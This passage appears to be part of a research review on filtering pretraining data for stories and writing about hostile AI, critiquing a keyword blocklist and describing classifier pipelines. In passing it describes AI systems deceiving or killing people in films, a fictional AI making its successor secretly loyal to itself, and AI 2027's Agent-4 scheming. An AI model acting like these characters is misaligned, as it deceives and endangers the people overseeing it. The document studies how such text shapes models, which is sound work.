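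Grading satire by its strength is harder than detecting it. In *Deceptive Humor* (2025), nine small and mid-sized language models sorted synthetic humorous comments into three levels of satire. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 42%, compared with about 33% for guessing. In one error the paper shows, a model gave the lowest level to a highly satirical comment that made its point indirectly.

A good detection score can also be misleading. Gupta and colleagues note that text classifiers trained on an earlier dataset of fake news and satire learned stylistic shortcuts instead of the content of the jokes. A classifier trained on The Onion, for example, may learn to recognise that publication's style instead of satire. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) partly addresses a related shortcut by replacing the names of people and organisations in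 its dataset with generic tags, so that a model has to judge the language and the context. Masking names such as HAL 9000 and OpenAI in some of the training documents could do the same here.

### Stories, and writing about stories

In a plot summary of *2001*, the ship's computer kills four of the five astronauts and refuses to let the last one back in. The summary's author is describing a film, not telling a story, so in one sense the whole summary is a mention. But summaries rarely repeat "in the film" in every sentence, and a model that reads one gets much the same account of what the computer did as it would from the story. That account may even be more concentrated in the summary, which includes only the events. It makes sense to label a summary as if it were the story when the concern is that a model will copy AI characters or learn to expect AIs to behave like them.

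Reviews are less uniform. A critic may spend one paragraph on the plot and eight on the acting. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, mentions *The Terminator*, *2001*, *Ex Machina*, *Westworld* and *The Matrix* in a single sentence, but tells hardly any of their plots. He argues that models need stories about machines that behave well, and describes Anthropic's efforts to write some. A classifier that relies on film titles would flag the essay for the wrong reason. The expectation rule provides a better reason, because Finn sincerely states that Claude acts like the AIs in those films when it falls back on its training data. People who write about self-fulfilling misalignment often have to say that AIs misbehave in order to explain the worry.

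Stories about sympathetic machines are hard to label mainly when the definition depends on whether a document approves of the machine's behaviour. In *Ex Machina*, an inventor keeps an android locked in his house. She wins the affection of a visitor, kills the inventor with the help of another android, and leaves the visitor locked inside. She has good reason to want to escape, and some viewers side with her. A definition based only on conduct would clearly include her, since she deceives one man and kills another. Chen and colleagues' proposal covers documents that encourage misbehaviour, so an annotator would have to decide whether a sympathetic portrait amounts to encouragement. A classifier that relies on sentiment to find evil machines may miss her, and may flag a story in which people mistreat a harmless robot, because that story is full of cruelty and fear.

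An AI in a story might spend two pages working out how to make its successor secretly loyal to itself, then tell its developers everything. Because of that ending, the copied-character and expectation rules don't cover the story, but the know-how rule still would if those two pages contained a usable method. It is unclear whether the story fits the broad target of Tice and colleagues, because it is about misalignment but the AI behaves well, and they counted natural examples of good behaviour separately in their labelled set.

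Examples of an AI refusing to do harm are rare, and training on synthetic ones made models better behaved. A filter that mislabels these refusals as malevolent behavior would therefore remove some of the most useful text about AI in the corpus.

Some documents are neither fiction nor ordinary non-fiction. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, is a forecast written as a story. In one passage, an AI called Agent-4 prepares to build its successor and proceeds carefully "so as not to vindicate the worriers". The passage has a scheming character and narrated events, like a novel, but *AI 2027* presents it as a serious account of what could happen. A filter limited to fiction might miss the passage, although it meets both the copied-character and the expectation rules.

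A format classifier like the one Wettig and colleagues built would be a reasonable starting point for separating fiction from non-fiction, but it sorts pages into general formats, and several of the documents above combine two. Its accuracy on a mixed web corpus would be weak evidence of its accuracy on stories about AI. Before relying on such a classifier, a developer should check its accuracy on forecasts told as stories, plot summaries and transcripts of staged tests. If it fails on those, a target rule that doesn't depend on genre is safer.

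### One passage in a long document

A novel with one hostile-AI scene counts as malevolent-AI fiction only if that scene makes up at least the minimum share of the text that the labeling rule requires, and nobody has shown how large that share must be to affect a model.

In a long document, a passage can also be far from the text that explains it. In an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, a guest argues that intelligence gave humans, rather than chimps, control of the planet, and that people are on course to build machines much smarter than themselves. This is the core of a standard argument for AI risk, but no machine in the passage does anything hostile, and hardly a word is threatening. An annotator who saw only those few sentences could reasonably leave them unflagged, because the conclusion they support comes elsewhere in the conversation.

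If annotators are shown more of a document to help them label it, they may see context that the trained model does not. Tice and colleagues trained their models on stretches of 2,048 tokens for most of pretraining. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, a 50,000-word novel would fill about 32 of these. If an AI plots murder in chapter 3 and repents in chapter 20, the model would never process the two together. A label based on the whole novel records what the author meant, but labeling each stretch separately may better predict the effect on a model, even though it ignores the ending.

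### Three documents that a published filter flagged

Tice and colleagues print three documents that their keyword list flagged, none of which describes an AI turning on people. In a separate analysis, they had a large language model, GPT-5.1, screen flagged documents, and it also marked these three for removal. All three come from the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on higher-quality text.

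One document that is hard to label reports on a public Defense Department hearing at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2019, which *Department of Defense discusses the ethics of AI use at Carnegie Mellon* (Pittsburgh Business Times, 2019) also covered. According to *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (Maderer, 2019), the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, was collecting views for a set of principles on the ethical use of AI. The document mentions a robot, land mines, weapons and an explosive that detonates. But the robot's job is to find mines, and one of the public comments recommends military AI to reduce civilian casualties.

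The AI in this document is a tool and makes no hostile choice, so none of the five rules applies. A report on the next session in the series would be harder for a keyword list to label correctly. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019) says that the speakers there included people from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The phrase "killer robots" occurs only in the organisation's name, so it counts as a mention.

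Reading more of the article can't settle whether a weapon that picks its own targets should count. Such a weapon is arguably an AI that makes choices and kills people, but it does so because a commander sent it. Anthis and colleagues cite Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans behind them. A label meant to find *misaligned* AIs should not cover a weapon that follows its orders.

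The remark about "genocidal conflict" comes from the transcript of an episode of The Jordan Harbinger Show with the futurist Byron Reese. The label looks even stranger beside the rest of the conversation. Reese opens by arguing that AI will create more jobs than people can fill and that giving people more intelligence can never be bad for them. The episode also covers honeybees, cave paintings and the origins of language.

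The training data contained only an excerpt of this, and whoever prepared it had added a comprehension question at the end about the name of the host's networking course. Of the five rules, only the broad category of Tice and colleagues can cover the excerpt, because another human-like species is, read literally, a non-human mind in conflict with humans. They read it as a remark about AIs, which shows how expecting a subject can affect how people read a document.

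The printed extract is the opening of The Next Web's *The 6 unholy AI systems thou shalt not develop* (2020). It calls misapplied AI "dangerous snake oil" and introduces a list of six types that ethical developers should avoid, but stops before naming any, so a reader could easily imagine autonomous weapons or a superintelligence.

The full article is about software that claims to predict crime, reoffending, gender, sexual orientation, intelligence and job performance. Its author deliberately leaves out autonomous weapons. He or she argues that these systems can't do what their makers claim, and that people suffer when employers and courts believe those claims. This is almost the opposite of a story about an overpowering machine. None of the five rules covers the article, but it is plainly AI-risk writing in the broad sense because it is sincere non-fiction about AI causing serious harm.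 Developers should flag it if they want all AI-risk writing, but not if they want only documents about hostile AIs.

Tice and colleagues also meant their filter to remove general discussion of AI. Two of the three documents fit that description, so for their experiment only the podcast transcript looks like a mistake. For anyone who wants to find only malevolent AIs, all three are false positives.

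### Must a warning look like the thing it warns against?

An author who warns against deception by AIs has to describe it, and a more detailed warning contains more of the text that the developer wants to avoid. A sceptic could therefore argue that no classifier will ever sort these documents properly. Gligorić and colleagues' results give this argument some support, since even GPT-4 confused many refutations with the claims they refuted.

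Authors arguably leave plenty of evidence of their attitude. Anthis and colleagues analysed news and social media with a method that retains some of the information in word order, and found recognisable ways of framing AI. But they relied on close reading and interviews to interpret the results. Their work shows that framing can be detected across a large collection, but not that a program can identify it in one document. The GPT-5.6 models' scores on satire are better evidence for single documents, because satire hides its author's attitude more than most warnings do.

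On balance, the reply is right that a good model with enough text can usually tell a warning from an endorsement. But disapproval takes a document out of the target only in Chen and colleagues' proposal, and even there a research paper that explains an effective method stays in. The copied-character and know-how rules ignore the author's attitude, so they include a warning that narrates a deception or explains a technique, even if its author clearly disapproves. The expectation rule depends on whether the author believes the claim, and people who issue warnings usually do, so it usually includes their warnings too.

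A developer who wants to remove harmful examples and keep all the warnings often can't do both, even with a better classifier, because the same sentences serve as both.

### When to read more and when to decide

More context would settle many of the hard cases. The rest of The Next Web's article shows which systems its author has in mind, and a fuller account of the Replit incident would show whether the agent misled anyone. The name of the website is often enough to identify satire. The annotator or model should see the whole document, its title and its source, at least whenever a first reading is uncertain.

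Other cases would remain open even if every annotator read every word:

- **Tools and weapons.** Does harm count when a person chose it and the machine only carried it out?
- **Disobedience.** Is it hostile to evade a restriction if nobody is hurt or deceived?
- **Hypotheticals.** Does a thought experiment count as a prediction of what it illustrates?
- **Justified harm.** Does it matter that the machine was a prisoner?
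- **Refusals.** Should a story stay in the corpus if its AI declines to act but explains the method first?
- **Proportion.** How much of a document has to qualify?

These are decisions about what the filter is for, so the people who commission it should make them and write them down before labelling starts. If annotators have to decide, each will do so privately, and their disagreements will look like carelessness. Some of the decisions may also turn out to be wrong once someone trains a model on the filtered data. Giving each of these groups its own tag would let a developer move all the thought experiments, for example, in or out of the target without anyone having to reread them.

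## How well does a keyword filter work?

The only published filter for this material relies almost entirely on a blocklist, a list of words and phrases whose presence flags a document. Tice and colleagues wrote the list and ran it over the web text they trained their models on. They aimed for high recall and accepted low precision because a missed document would weaken their experiment, whereas they could replace a wrongly discarded one with other web text.

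### The list and its two rules

The list, in Appendix H of their paper, has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | needs a partner |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | needs an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | needs an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | needs an entity |
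| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | needs an entity |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | flags at once |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | flags at once |
| AI companies and labs | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | flags at once |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | flags at once |

Any one of the 221 terms in the bottom four categories is enough to flag a document. HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS are murderous computers from *2001*, the *Terminator* films and the video game *Portal*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LLM stands for large language model, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models.

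The other 464 terms work only in pairs. The program flags a document if it contains one of the 128 entity terms and one of the 336 negative or risk terms, in any order and at any distance. That makes 43,008 possible pairs. This rule is a rough version of two questions from the attribute scheme, whether a text contains an AI that makes choices and whether that AI does something hostile. But the rule doesn't check that the AI is the one acting with hostility, so it can flag a story in which a robot appears in the opening paragraph and a human kills someone in the last.

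The program ignores capitalization and searches the whole document. It presumably matches only whole words, because "ai" also occurs inside "said" and "rain", and a filter that counted those matches would flag far more of the web than this one does.

### Four texts worked by hand

The published example terms are enough to run the rules on four invented texts:

| Text | Matching terms | Flagged? | Malevolent-AI fiction? |
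|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspects the robot. It kills slowly, by turning down the heating, and it always calls the ambulance itself. | robot + kills | yes | yes |
| A transformer on Mill Road caught fire in Sunday's storm. Crews expect to restore power to 400 homes by noon. | transformer | yes | no |
| Our Year 9 robot scored two goals in Saturday's final and then drove into a bin. | robot + goals | yes | no |
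| The house stopped opening its windows for Anna in March. By May it was reading her letters first, and when the doctor came it told him, in her voice, that she had moved away. | none | no | yes |

Only one of the filter's three flags is correct, and it catches one of the two hostile machines. Most real pages are easier to classify than these examples, so we can't use this score to estimate the filter's accuracy on the web, but each error has a cause that would recur there.

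The filter misclassifies the power-cut report because "transformer" has two meanings, and the same problem affects several other terms that flag a document on a single match. LLM is also the usual abbreviation for a Master of Laws degree, so the filter would remove a law school's list of courses. MIRI is also an infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope, and Skynet is also a series of British military satellites. Because the filter ignores capitals, it can't distinguish the company Anthropic from the anthropic principle, an idea in cosmology. Unless the patterns contain exceptions that the appendix doesn't describe, the filter discards every page that uses one of these words in its other sense.

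The school report uses "robot" in its ordinary sense, but the filter wrongly flags it because the word appears with "goals". The rule counts "goals" as a negative noun because people who write about AI risk worry about the goals of machines, but most goals on the web are the kind scored in sports. The rule also ignores negation and the writer's attitude, so it matches "No robot in this factory is dangerous" and an essay that mocks the fear of evil robots.

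A story in which an AI considers a dangerous act and refuses it would also meet the rule. Most of the synthetic documents in which Tice and colleagues showed AIs rejecting a misaligned action probably would too. Anyone who uses this kind of filter and also adds good examples has to run the filter first, and it will still remove the natural good examples already in the corpus.

The filter misses the story about the house because the villain's nature is never stated. "House" is unlikely to be among the 128 entity terms, and adding it would flag harmless pages, such as estate agents' listings that mention a dangerous staircase. Literary fiction often leaves readers to infer such details, so the filter may be weakest on the better-written stories.

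Verb forms also affect what the filter catches. The robot story and the three published examples of negative verbs are in the present tense, but most fiction is in the past tense. If the list includes four forms of each verb (kill, kills, killed, killing), its 172 entries cover only 43 different verbs. If it includes fewer forms, the filter can miss some past-tense stories about robots that kill.

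### Long documents are easier to flag

The paired rule ignores the distance between the two terms, so longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms. Suppose an entity term appears by chance in 1% of 500-word passages, a negative term appears in 30%, and the two are independent. A 500-word page then has a 0.3% chance of containing both. A 50,000-word book consists of 100 such passages, so it is almost certain to contain a negative term, and its chance of containing an entity term is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The rule would remove, for example, a family saga in which one character buys a robot vacuum cleaner.

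These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any rule that searches a whole document for two common words. Such a rule would flag novels, interview transcripts and court judgments more often than recipes. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which is a share of tokens, since the paper reports 453.5 billion unique tokens left from 500 billion. If long documents are flagged more often, the share of documents flagged is lower.

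### Which terms fired most

Tice and colleagues found that the paired rule produced most of the flags, followed by general AI terms. Yet the 20 most frequent triggers are mostly technical terms that need no partner, such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". This is because the paired rule's flags are spread over thousands of pairs, few of which are common enough to rank highly.

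Two pairs that did rank highly are "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". Tice and colleagues describe both as related to AI safety, and MI presumably stands for machine intelligence. But doctors use MI for myocardial infarction, a heart attack, and articles about heart attacks nearly always mention risk. "Agents" can also mean chemotherapy drugs, microbes or insurance sellers.

Indirect evidence suggests that these other meanings matter. Tice and colleagues describe the text their blocklist captures as technical documents, articles and online essays, mainly about science, software, biology or ecology, and the military or government. Biology is a surprising subject for an AI filter to capture so often, and medical uses of "MI" and "agents" would help explain it. Reading a few dozen of the documents that each pair matches would show whether those uses are the reason.

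Fiction does not appear in that description. The filter surely catches some, since it flags any story that names Skynet, but stories are probably a small part of what it removes.

A tutorial on neural networks is a correct match for Tice and colleagues but a false positive for a developer who wants only malevolent-AI fiction. For that developer, "machine learning" is one of the worst terms on the list. The paired rule also matches The Next Web's article about "dangerous snake oil", because it contains both "AI" and "dangerous".

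Appendix H gives no precision figure for either target. A filter can't correctly flag more target text than the corpus contains, so its precision can't be higher than the target's prevalence divided by the flag rate. If malevolent-AI fiction, the narrower target, made up 0.1% of the text, a filter that flagged 9.3% of the text would have a precision of at most 1.1%, even if it caught every story. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but prevalence would have to be at least 4.65% for half the flagged text to be on target.

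Someone could measure the filter's precision in a day or two by judging 100 flagged documents drawn at random. The estimate would be within about 10 percentage points of the true figure, with 95% confidence. This effort would be very small compared with the 20,000 GPU hours that Tice and colleagues used for each model.

### The test on 529 documents

Tice and colleagues checked recall using the 529 documents they had labelled. They required the keyword list to catch all 230 documents in their broad target category and to flag less than 10% of the training data. The final list met the second criterion, flagging 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. In their December 2025 summary of the study, they say that the list captures "nearly all negative portrayals of AI".

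The 230 documents are weak support for that claim, mainly because the list was written to catch them, so they aren't an independent check on it. Someone who writes a blocklist by hand can always reach full recall on a fixed set of documents by adding terms for the ones it misses. If the story about the house were in the set, adding "reading her letters" would catch it and raise the score, but the list would be no better at finding the next story, about a lighthouse. A list of 230 phrases, one copied from each document, would score 100% and might find nothing else on the web. The real list is much more general, but it does have about three terms for every document it had to catch.

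The usual remedy is to keep some labelled documents out of sight until the list is finished. Even then, a perfect score on 230 documents leaves some doubt. If a filter misses a share *m* of target documents, its chance of catching 230 in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>230</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/230</sup> ≈ 0.013

A filter that misses 1.3% of its target would therefore still pass such a test one time in 20. In a corpus with a million target documents, it would miss 13,000. That miss rate would be excellent for most purposes, so the size of the test set is a minor problem compared with how Tice and colleagues chose what to put in it.

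The documents came mainly from three places:

- pages in DCLM, the web corpus they used for pretraining, that contained science-fiction terms
- LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years
- a published collection of AI safety literature.

All three sources favour a keyword filter. A page found by searching for science-fiction terms contains at least one of them, and if that term is also on the blocklist, the filter will catch the page. LessWrong posts and safety papers are full of "AI", "misaligned" and "existential risk". The story about the house is very unlikely to have entered the test set from any of these sources, because it has no telltale words to search for and isn't about AI safety research.

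A larger test sample from the same places would miss the same kinds of documents. Suppose that 70% of the target documents in a corpus resemble the ones in the test, and that the filter catches all of those and half of the rest. Its recall is 85% on the corpus but 100% on the test, however many documents the test includes.

One way to find target pages that the filter misses is to read a random sample of the pages it did not flag. This is slow. If 1 unflagged page in 2,000 belongs to the target, a reader needs about 6,000 pages for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would be quicker to collect stories in a way that doesn't depend on their wording, such as from a librarian's catalogue of fiction about artificial minds, and then run the filter on the full texts. That would measure recall on published fiction rather than web fiction, but the sample would include some AI villains that are never called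 robots.

The other 299 labelled documents could have provided a partial check on false alarms, because some of them have nothing to do with AI, but Appendix H reports only the recall goal.

### Can better rules fix it?

The simplest repair is to delete or narrow the worst terms. Replacing "transformer" with "transformer model" would stop the filter from flagging the power-cut report, and making it case-sensitive would stop it from flagging mentions of the anthropic principle. Because the program can record which term triggered each flag, a developer could read 50 documents for each of the 20 most frequent triggers, 1,000 in all, and drop the terms that mostly flag irrelevant documents. This is probably the best use of a few days' work on such a list. It lowers recall slightly, because the filter will miss relevant papers that use "transformer" but no other listed term.

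Requiring the two words of a pair to occur in the same sentence would reduce accidental matches in long documents, but it does badly on the four texts. The filter still wrongly flags the school report, because the robot and its goals share a sentence. It also loses its only correct flag, because the murderous robot is in one sentence and "kills" is in the next, with "it" as the subject. Stories usually refer to their characters by pronoun. Requiring the two words to be within 50 words of each other instead would keep the correct flag, but it would also keep the false one.

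Another option is to require several keyword matches before flagging a document. This works better for technical writing, where keywords appear often, than for fiction, because a short story may use a keyword for its machine only once.

None of these changes helps with the story about the house, because it contains no suspicious word to add to the list. The story is sinister because the thing reading Anna's letters also lies to the doctor, and a rule about which words occur can't express that. Longer lists also flag more data. Tice and colleagues were already flagging 9.30% of their pretraining data against a limit of 10%, so they could add common words only by removing others.

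The list will also become outdated. DCLM consists of pages that Common Crawl gathered before 2023, when far fewer people had reason to mention OpenAI or large language models. The same rules would presumably flag a much larger share of a recent crawl, mostly pages about products and share prices. They will also miss new companies and new fictional machines until someone adds them to the list. The terms are in English, which would be a problem for a multilingual corpus, though it wasn't for Tice and colleagues' English-language models.

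### What a word list is still good for

Tice and colleagues call their method "likely unsuitable for production training runs" and suggest trained classifiers and multi-stage filters as more precise alternatives. A word list was still a reasonable choice for their experiment, because it needs no training data or graphics processors, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone see why a page was removed. The false alarms did little visible damage, since the filtered model scored about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one. They do make it harder to say what the experiment removed, because the corpus lost some cardiology and military news along with the AI discourse.

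A keyword list can waste less data if it only selects documents for a trained classifier to judge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The blocklist alone removed about 10% of the training data, about the same share as Tice and colleagues' list, and the researchers were surprised at how little this affected unrelated knowledge. For the smaller, later part of the training data, they also used a multi-stage filter that sent documents with at least two blocked terms to a trained classifier for the final decision.

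When a word list is used to select documents for a better classifier, a false alarm only adds the time needed to check the document again, so the list can include words like "transformer". Misses are permanent, because documents the list doesn't flag never reach the classifier. They are easier to avoid in EleutherAI's subject, since it is hard to explain how to grow a pathogen without naming it or the equipment, but a story about a hostile machine can avoid technical terms entirely. A developer filtering for malevolent-AI fiction therefore needs to send the classifier some unflagged documents too, if only to find out what the list misses.

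## How can a trained classifier be built and run on a whole corpus?

A keyword list misses any story that never calls its villain a machine. A trained classifier has a better chance of finding such a story because it can use more than the presence of a word. Developers train it on thousands of labelled documents, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels. Nobody has published such a classifier for malevolent-AI fiction or AI-risk writing. The two best-documented precedents, from EleutherAI and from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, both target knowledge related to weapons. They are good evidence about how to build a filter but weaker evidence about how well one would work on stories.

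### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest kind is a *bag-of-words* classifier. It counts the words in a document, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and adds the results to a fixed starting value. Suppose the starting value is −2 and the weights are 1.5 for "robot", 1 for "kills" and −0.5 for "goals". A story with one "robot" and one "kills" gets −2 + 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. A report of a school robot that scored two goals gets −2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −1. With a threshold of 0, the classifier flags the story but not the report, whereas the AI-discourse blocklist would flag both.

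This kind of classifier ignores word order, so "the robot attacked the engineer" and "the engineer attacked the robot" get the same score. FastText, a widely used program of this type, can also count pairs of neighbouring words, so it can score the two sentences differently because "robot attacked" appears only in the first. But no pair of neighbouring words can show that the narrator of a long story is a computer.

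A *small encoder* is a language model, usually with 100 to 400 million parameters, that converts a passage into numbers, which a final layer uses to compute a score. The numbers for each word depend on the words before and after it, so an encoder can connect "it" in "it opened the outer door" with a computer mentioned two sentences earlier. ModernBERT, the encoder that EleutherAI used, can process 8,192 tokens (about 6,300 words) at a time.

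A *prompted large model* needs no extra training. The developer writes the definition, adds the document and asks for a label. One request can cover every attribute in a labelling scheme, and large models handle satire much better than small ones.

The drawback is the amount of computation required. By a common estimate, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. The table uses these figures to compare the computation each classifier needs to process a 1,000-token document with the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it.

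| Classifier | Parameters | Operations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, with pairs | n/a | under a million | almost nothing |
| Encoder used by Wettig and colleagues | 140 million | 280 billion | 0.7% |
| ModernBERT-Large | about 400 million | 800 billion | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 405 billion | 810 trillion | 20 times |

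Labelling takes a smaller share of the training compute for larger models, because training compute grows with the size of the model while the compute needed for labelling stays the same. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, labelling the whole corpus would take about 0.13% of the training compute with ModernBERT-Large and about 23% with Llama 3.3 70B.

Timings from a real run are another reason to use small classifiers. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a mid-size model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write a short comment on each of 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of their corpus. This took about 13,000 GPU-hours, or 0.9 seconds of one GPU's time per document, while training their 3-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus took 6,300 GPU-hours. A label takes less compute to produce than a comment because it is shorter, but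 the model still has to process the instructions and the document. Compute also depends on the choice of model. For a workload twice the size of the commenting run, their estimates for candidate models ranged from 10,800 to 1.7 million GPU-hours.

### From seed documents to a working filter

Because large models label well and small ones run cheaply, the usual method is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small model to copy it:

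1. Collect seed documents, which are clear examples of the target and of text outside it.
2. Draw a sample of real web pages and have a large model label them according to the written definition.
3. Check some of the labels by hand, correct the instructions, and repeat.
4. Train a small model on the labels.
5. Set a threshold, using labelled documents that the small model has not trained on.
6. Run the small model on the whole corpus and save the scores, so that a later change of threshold doesn't require another run.

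Seeds are necessary because a random sample contains too few examples of a rare target. If 1 page in 1,000 matches the target, labeling 100,000 random pages yields only about 100 positive examples. A developer can train a rough classifier on the seeds, use it to pick out likely pages, and have the large model label those along with a random selection. Including the random pages trains the small model on ordinary web pages, which make up nearly everything it will score.

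When Wettig and colleagues had Llama models label web pages, they gave the models five borderline examples, each with an explanation of the right answer. They shuffled the examples and the list of categories for every page, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to each category, so that the small model could learn which pages were doubtful. Reshuffling the lists still changed the largest model's answer on 2% to 3% of the pages it had labelled with fairly high confidence.

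Checking a large model's labels by hand is hard because most of its mistakes are among the pages it did not flag. Suppose it labels 100,000 pages and flags 2,000. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged pages and find 170 on target, so about 1,700 of the 2,000 flags are right. They also read 400 unflagged pages and find 2 on target. At that rate of 0.5%, the model missed about 490 pages among the 98,000 it did not flag, so its recall is about 1,700 out of 2,190, or 78%. This estimate depends on just two pages, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 97%. Reviewers learn more by reading the unflagged pages that the rough classifier scored highest, as long as they account for that selection when they calculate recall.

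Improving the instructions can also take many revisions. Minder and colleagues revised a judging model's prompt about 50 times to raise its agreement with human reviewers from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55. The judge rated the quality of comments, so these figures may not apply to classifying web pages. Even with the same prompt, the kappa could change by about 0.13 between runs, so a developer who tests each revision only once can easily mistake this variation for progress.

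The small model benefits from both more labels and better ones. Wettig and colleagues trained their format classifier first on a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, then on 80,000 from the 405-billion-parameter one. Compared with single-stage training, this raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% and accuracy on the worst category from 74.1% to 80.5%. The larger gain on the worst category is encouraging for anyone whose target is rare.

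The test documents have to differ from the training documents in the same ways that the corpus will. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained on false statements, used a bag-of-words classifier to distinguish two sets of false answers about seven facts, each set produced by a different method. The classifier was 89.3% accurate when answers about every fact appeared in both the training and test data. When it was trained on six facts and tested on the seventh, it was 59.6% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

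The equivalent mistake here would be to put some pages about *The Terminator* in the training data and others in the test. The classifier could score well by learning the names in the film. A fairer test holds out whole franchises, websites and news events.

### EleutherAI's filter for biological knowledge

EleutherAI's researchers targeted dual-use biology, such as research on making viruses more transmissible. They could start with scientific papers that an earlier project had already sorted into two groups: 24,453 containing such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology.

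To build a blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. They dropped terms that occurred mainly in general biology papers, which left 6,178, about nine times as many as in the AI-discourse blocklist. Documents with at least two of these terms go on to the next stage. They made up 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% in the smaller, later part.

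They tested the blocklist on a set of papers and related documents, then on a mixed set that also included web pages:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, rewritten papers and related documents | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 98.21% | 44.02% |

Neither row shows how much target text the blocklist misses on the web. The blocklist had already selected every web page in the mixed set, so it catches all the target pages among them and wrongly flags all the others. Adding these pages was bound to raise recall and lower precision. The other target documents are papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of those papers. Neither set includes web pages that convey the same knowledge in plainer words.

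Llama labelled about 75,000 of the web pages that the blocklist selected and put 11% in the target class. If its labels are right and the sample is typical, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist selects are false alarms, so a second stage is worth having.

That stage is a ModernBERT-Large classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 documents:

| Source | Target | Non-target |
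|---|---|---|
| Existing research collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| The same documents, rewritten by a model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The rewritten documents address *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a classifier learns from and the data it has to classify. Nearly all the original examples were scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge could also appear in a lecture, a news article or an exam. The researchers therefore used a language model to rewrite each target paper in all three forms. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not score well by recognising a paper it had already seen. The web pages reduce the shift further, though they supply less than a tenth of the target examples.

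ModernBERT did better than two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, and the researchers attribute this to its longer context window. The program splits documents longer than this window into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.0105, it flagged about 5% of the later training data, roughly half of what the blocklist alone would have removed.

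EleutherAI gives no precision or recall for the ModernBERT classifier, or for the two stages together. The evidence that the filter works is indirect, and comes from measuring what models trained on the filtered data learned.

The whole procedure, applied to all the training data, took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. About half of those operations went on rewriting documents, 29% on running the finished classifier (about 0.25% of the compute used to train the model), 17% on labelling web pages with Llama, and 2% on training the classifier.

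Arithmetic operations are an incomplete measure of the computing resources that filtering uses, though. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the roughly 15,600 that a training run takes. The GPUs may have spent much of that time waiting for data, so a more careful set-up would probably take fewer GPU-hours.

Running ModernBERT on every document, without the blocklist, would have taken about 2.9% of the training compute if the other documents were as long as the ones the blocklist picked out. They are probably shorter, which would lower the figure. The blocklist saved a small part of the compute budget but lost an unknown amount of recall on web text, a trade-off that is reasonable for virology but worse for stories.

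### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues compared several types of classifier on one task, finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Method | How it scores a document | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | learns from labelled examples | much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted classifier | applies a written description of harmful content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
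| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | compares the predictions of two models, one of them trained on harmful text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | the same, but with harmful examples in one model's prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | counts words and pairs of words | far cheaper than the small model |
| Named entities | measures the density of listed names | none; the cheapest method |

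Holdout loss uses a "canary" model trained to specialise in harmful text. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the canary's training text. A canary trained on stories about murderous computers might also get better at predicting science fiction in general, so it would need to be compared with a model trained on stories about friendly computers.

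The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For harmful examples, a version of the model without the usual safety training answered questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. The researchers left the named-entity method out of this comparison because it targets only some kinds of harm.

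They scored the rest by F1, the usual form of the F-score, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

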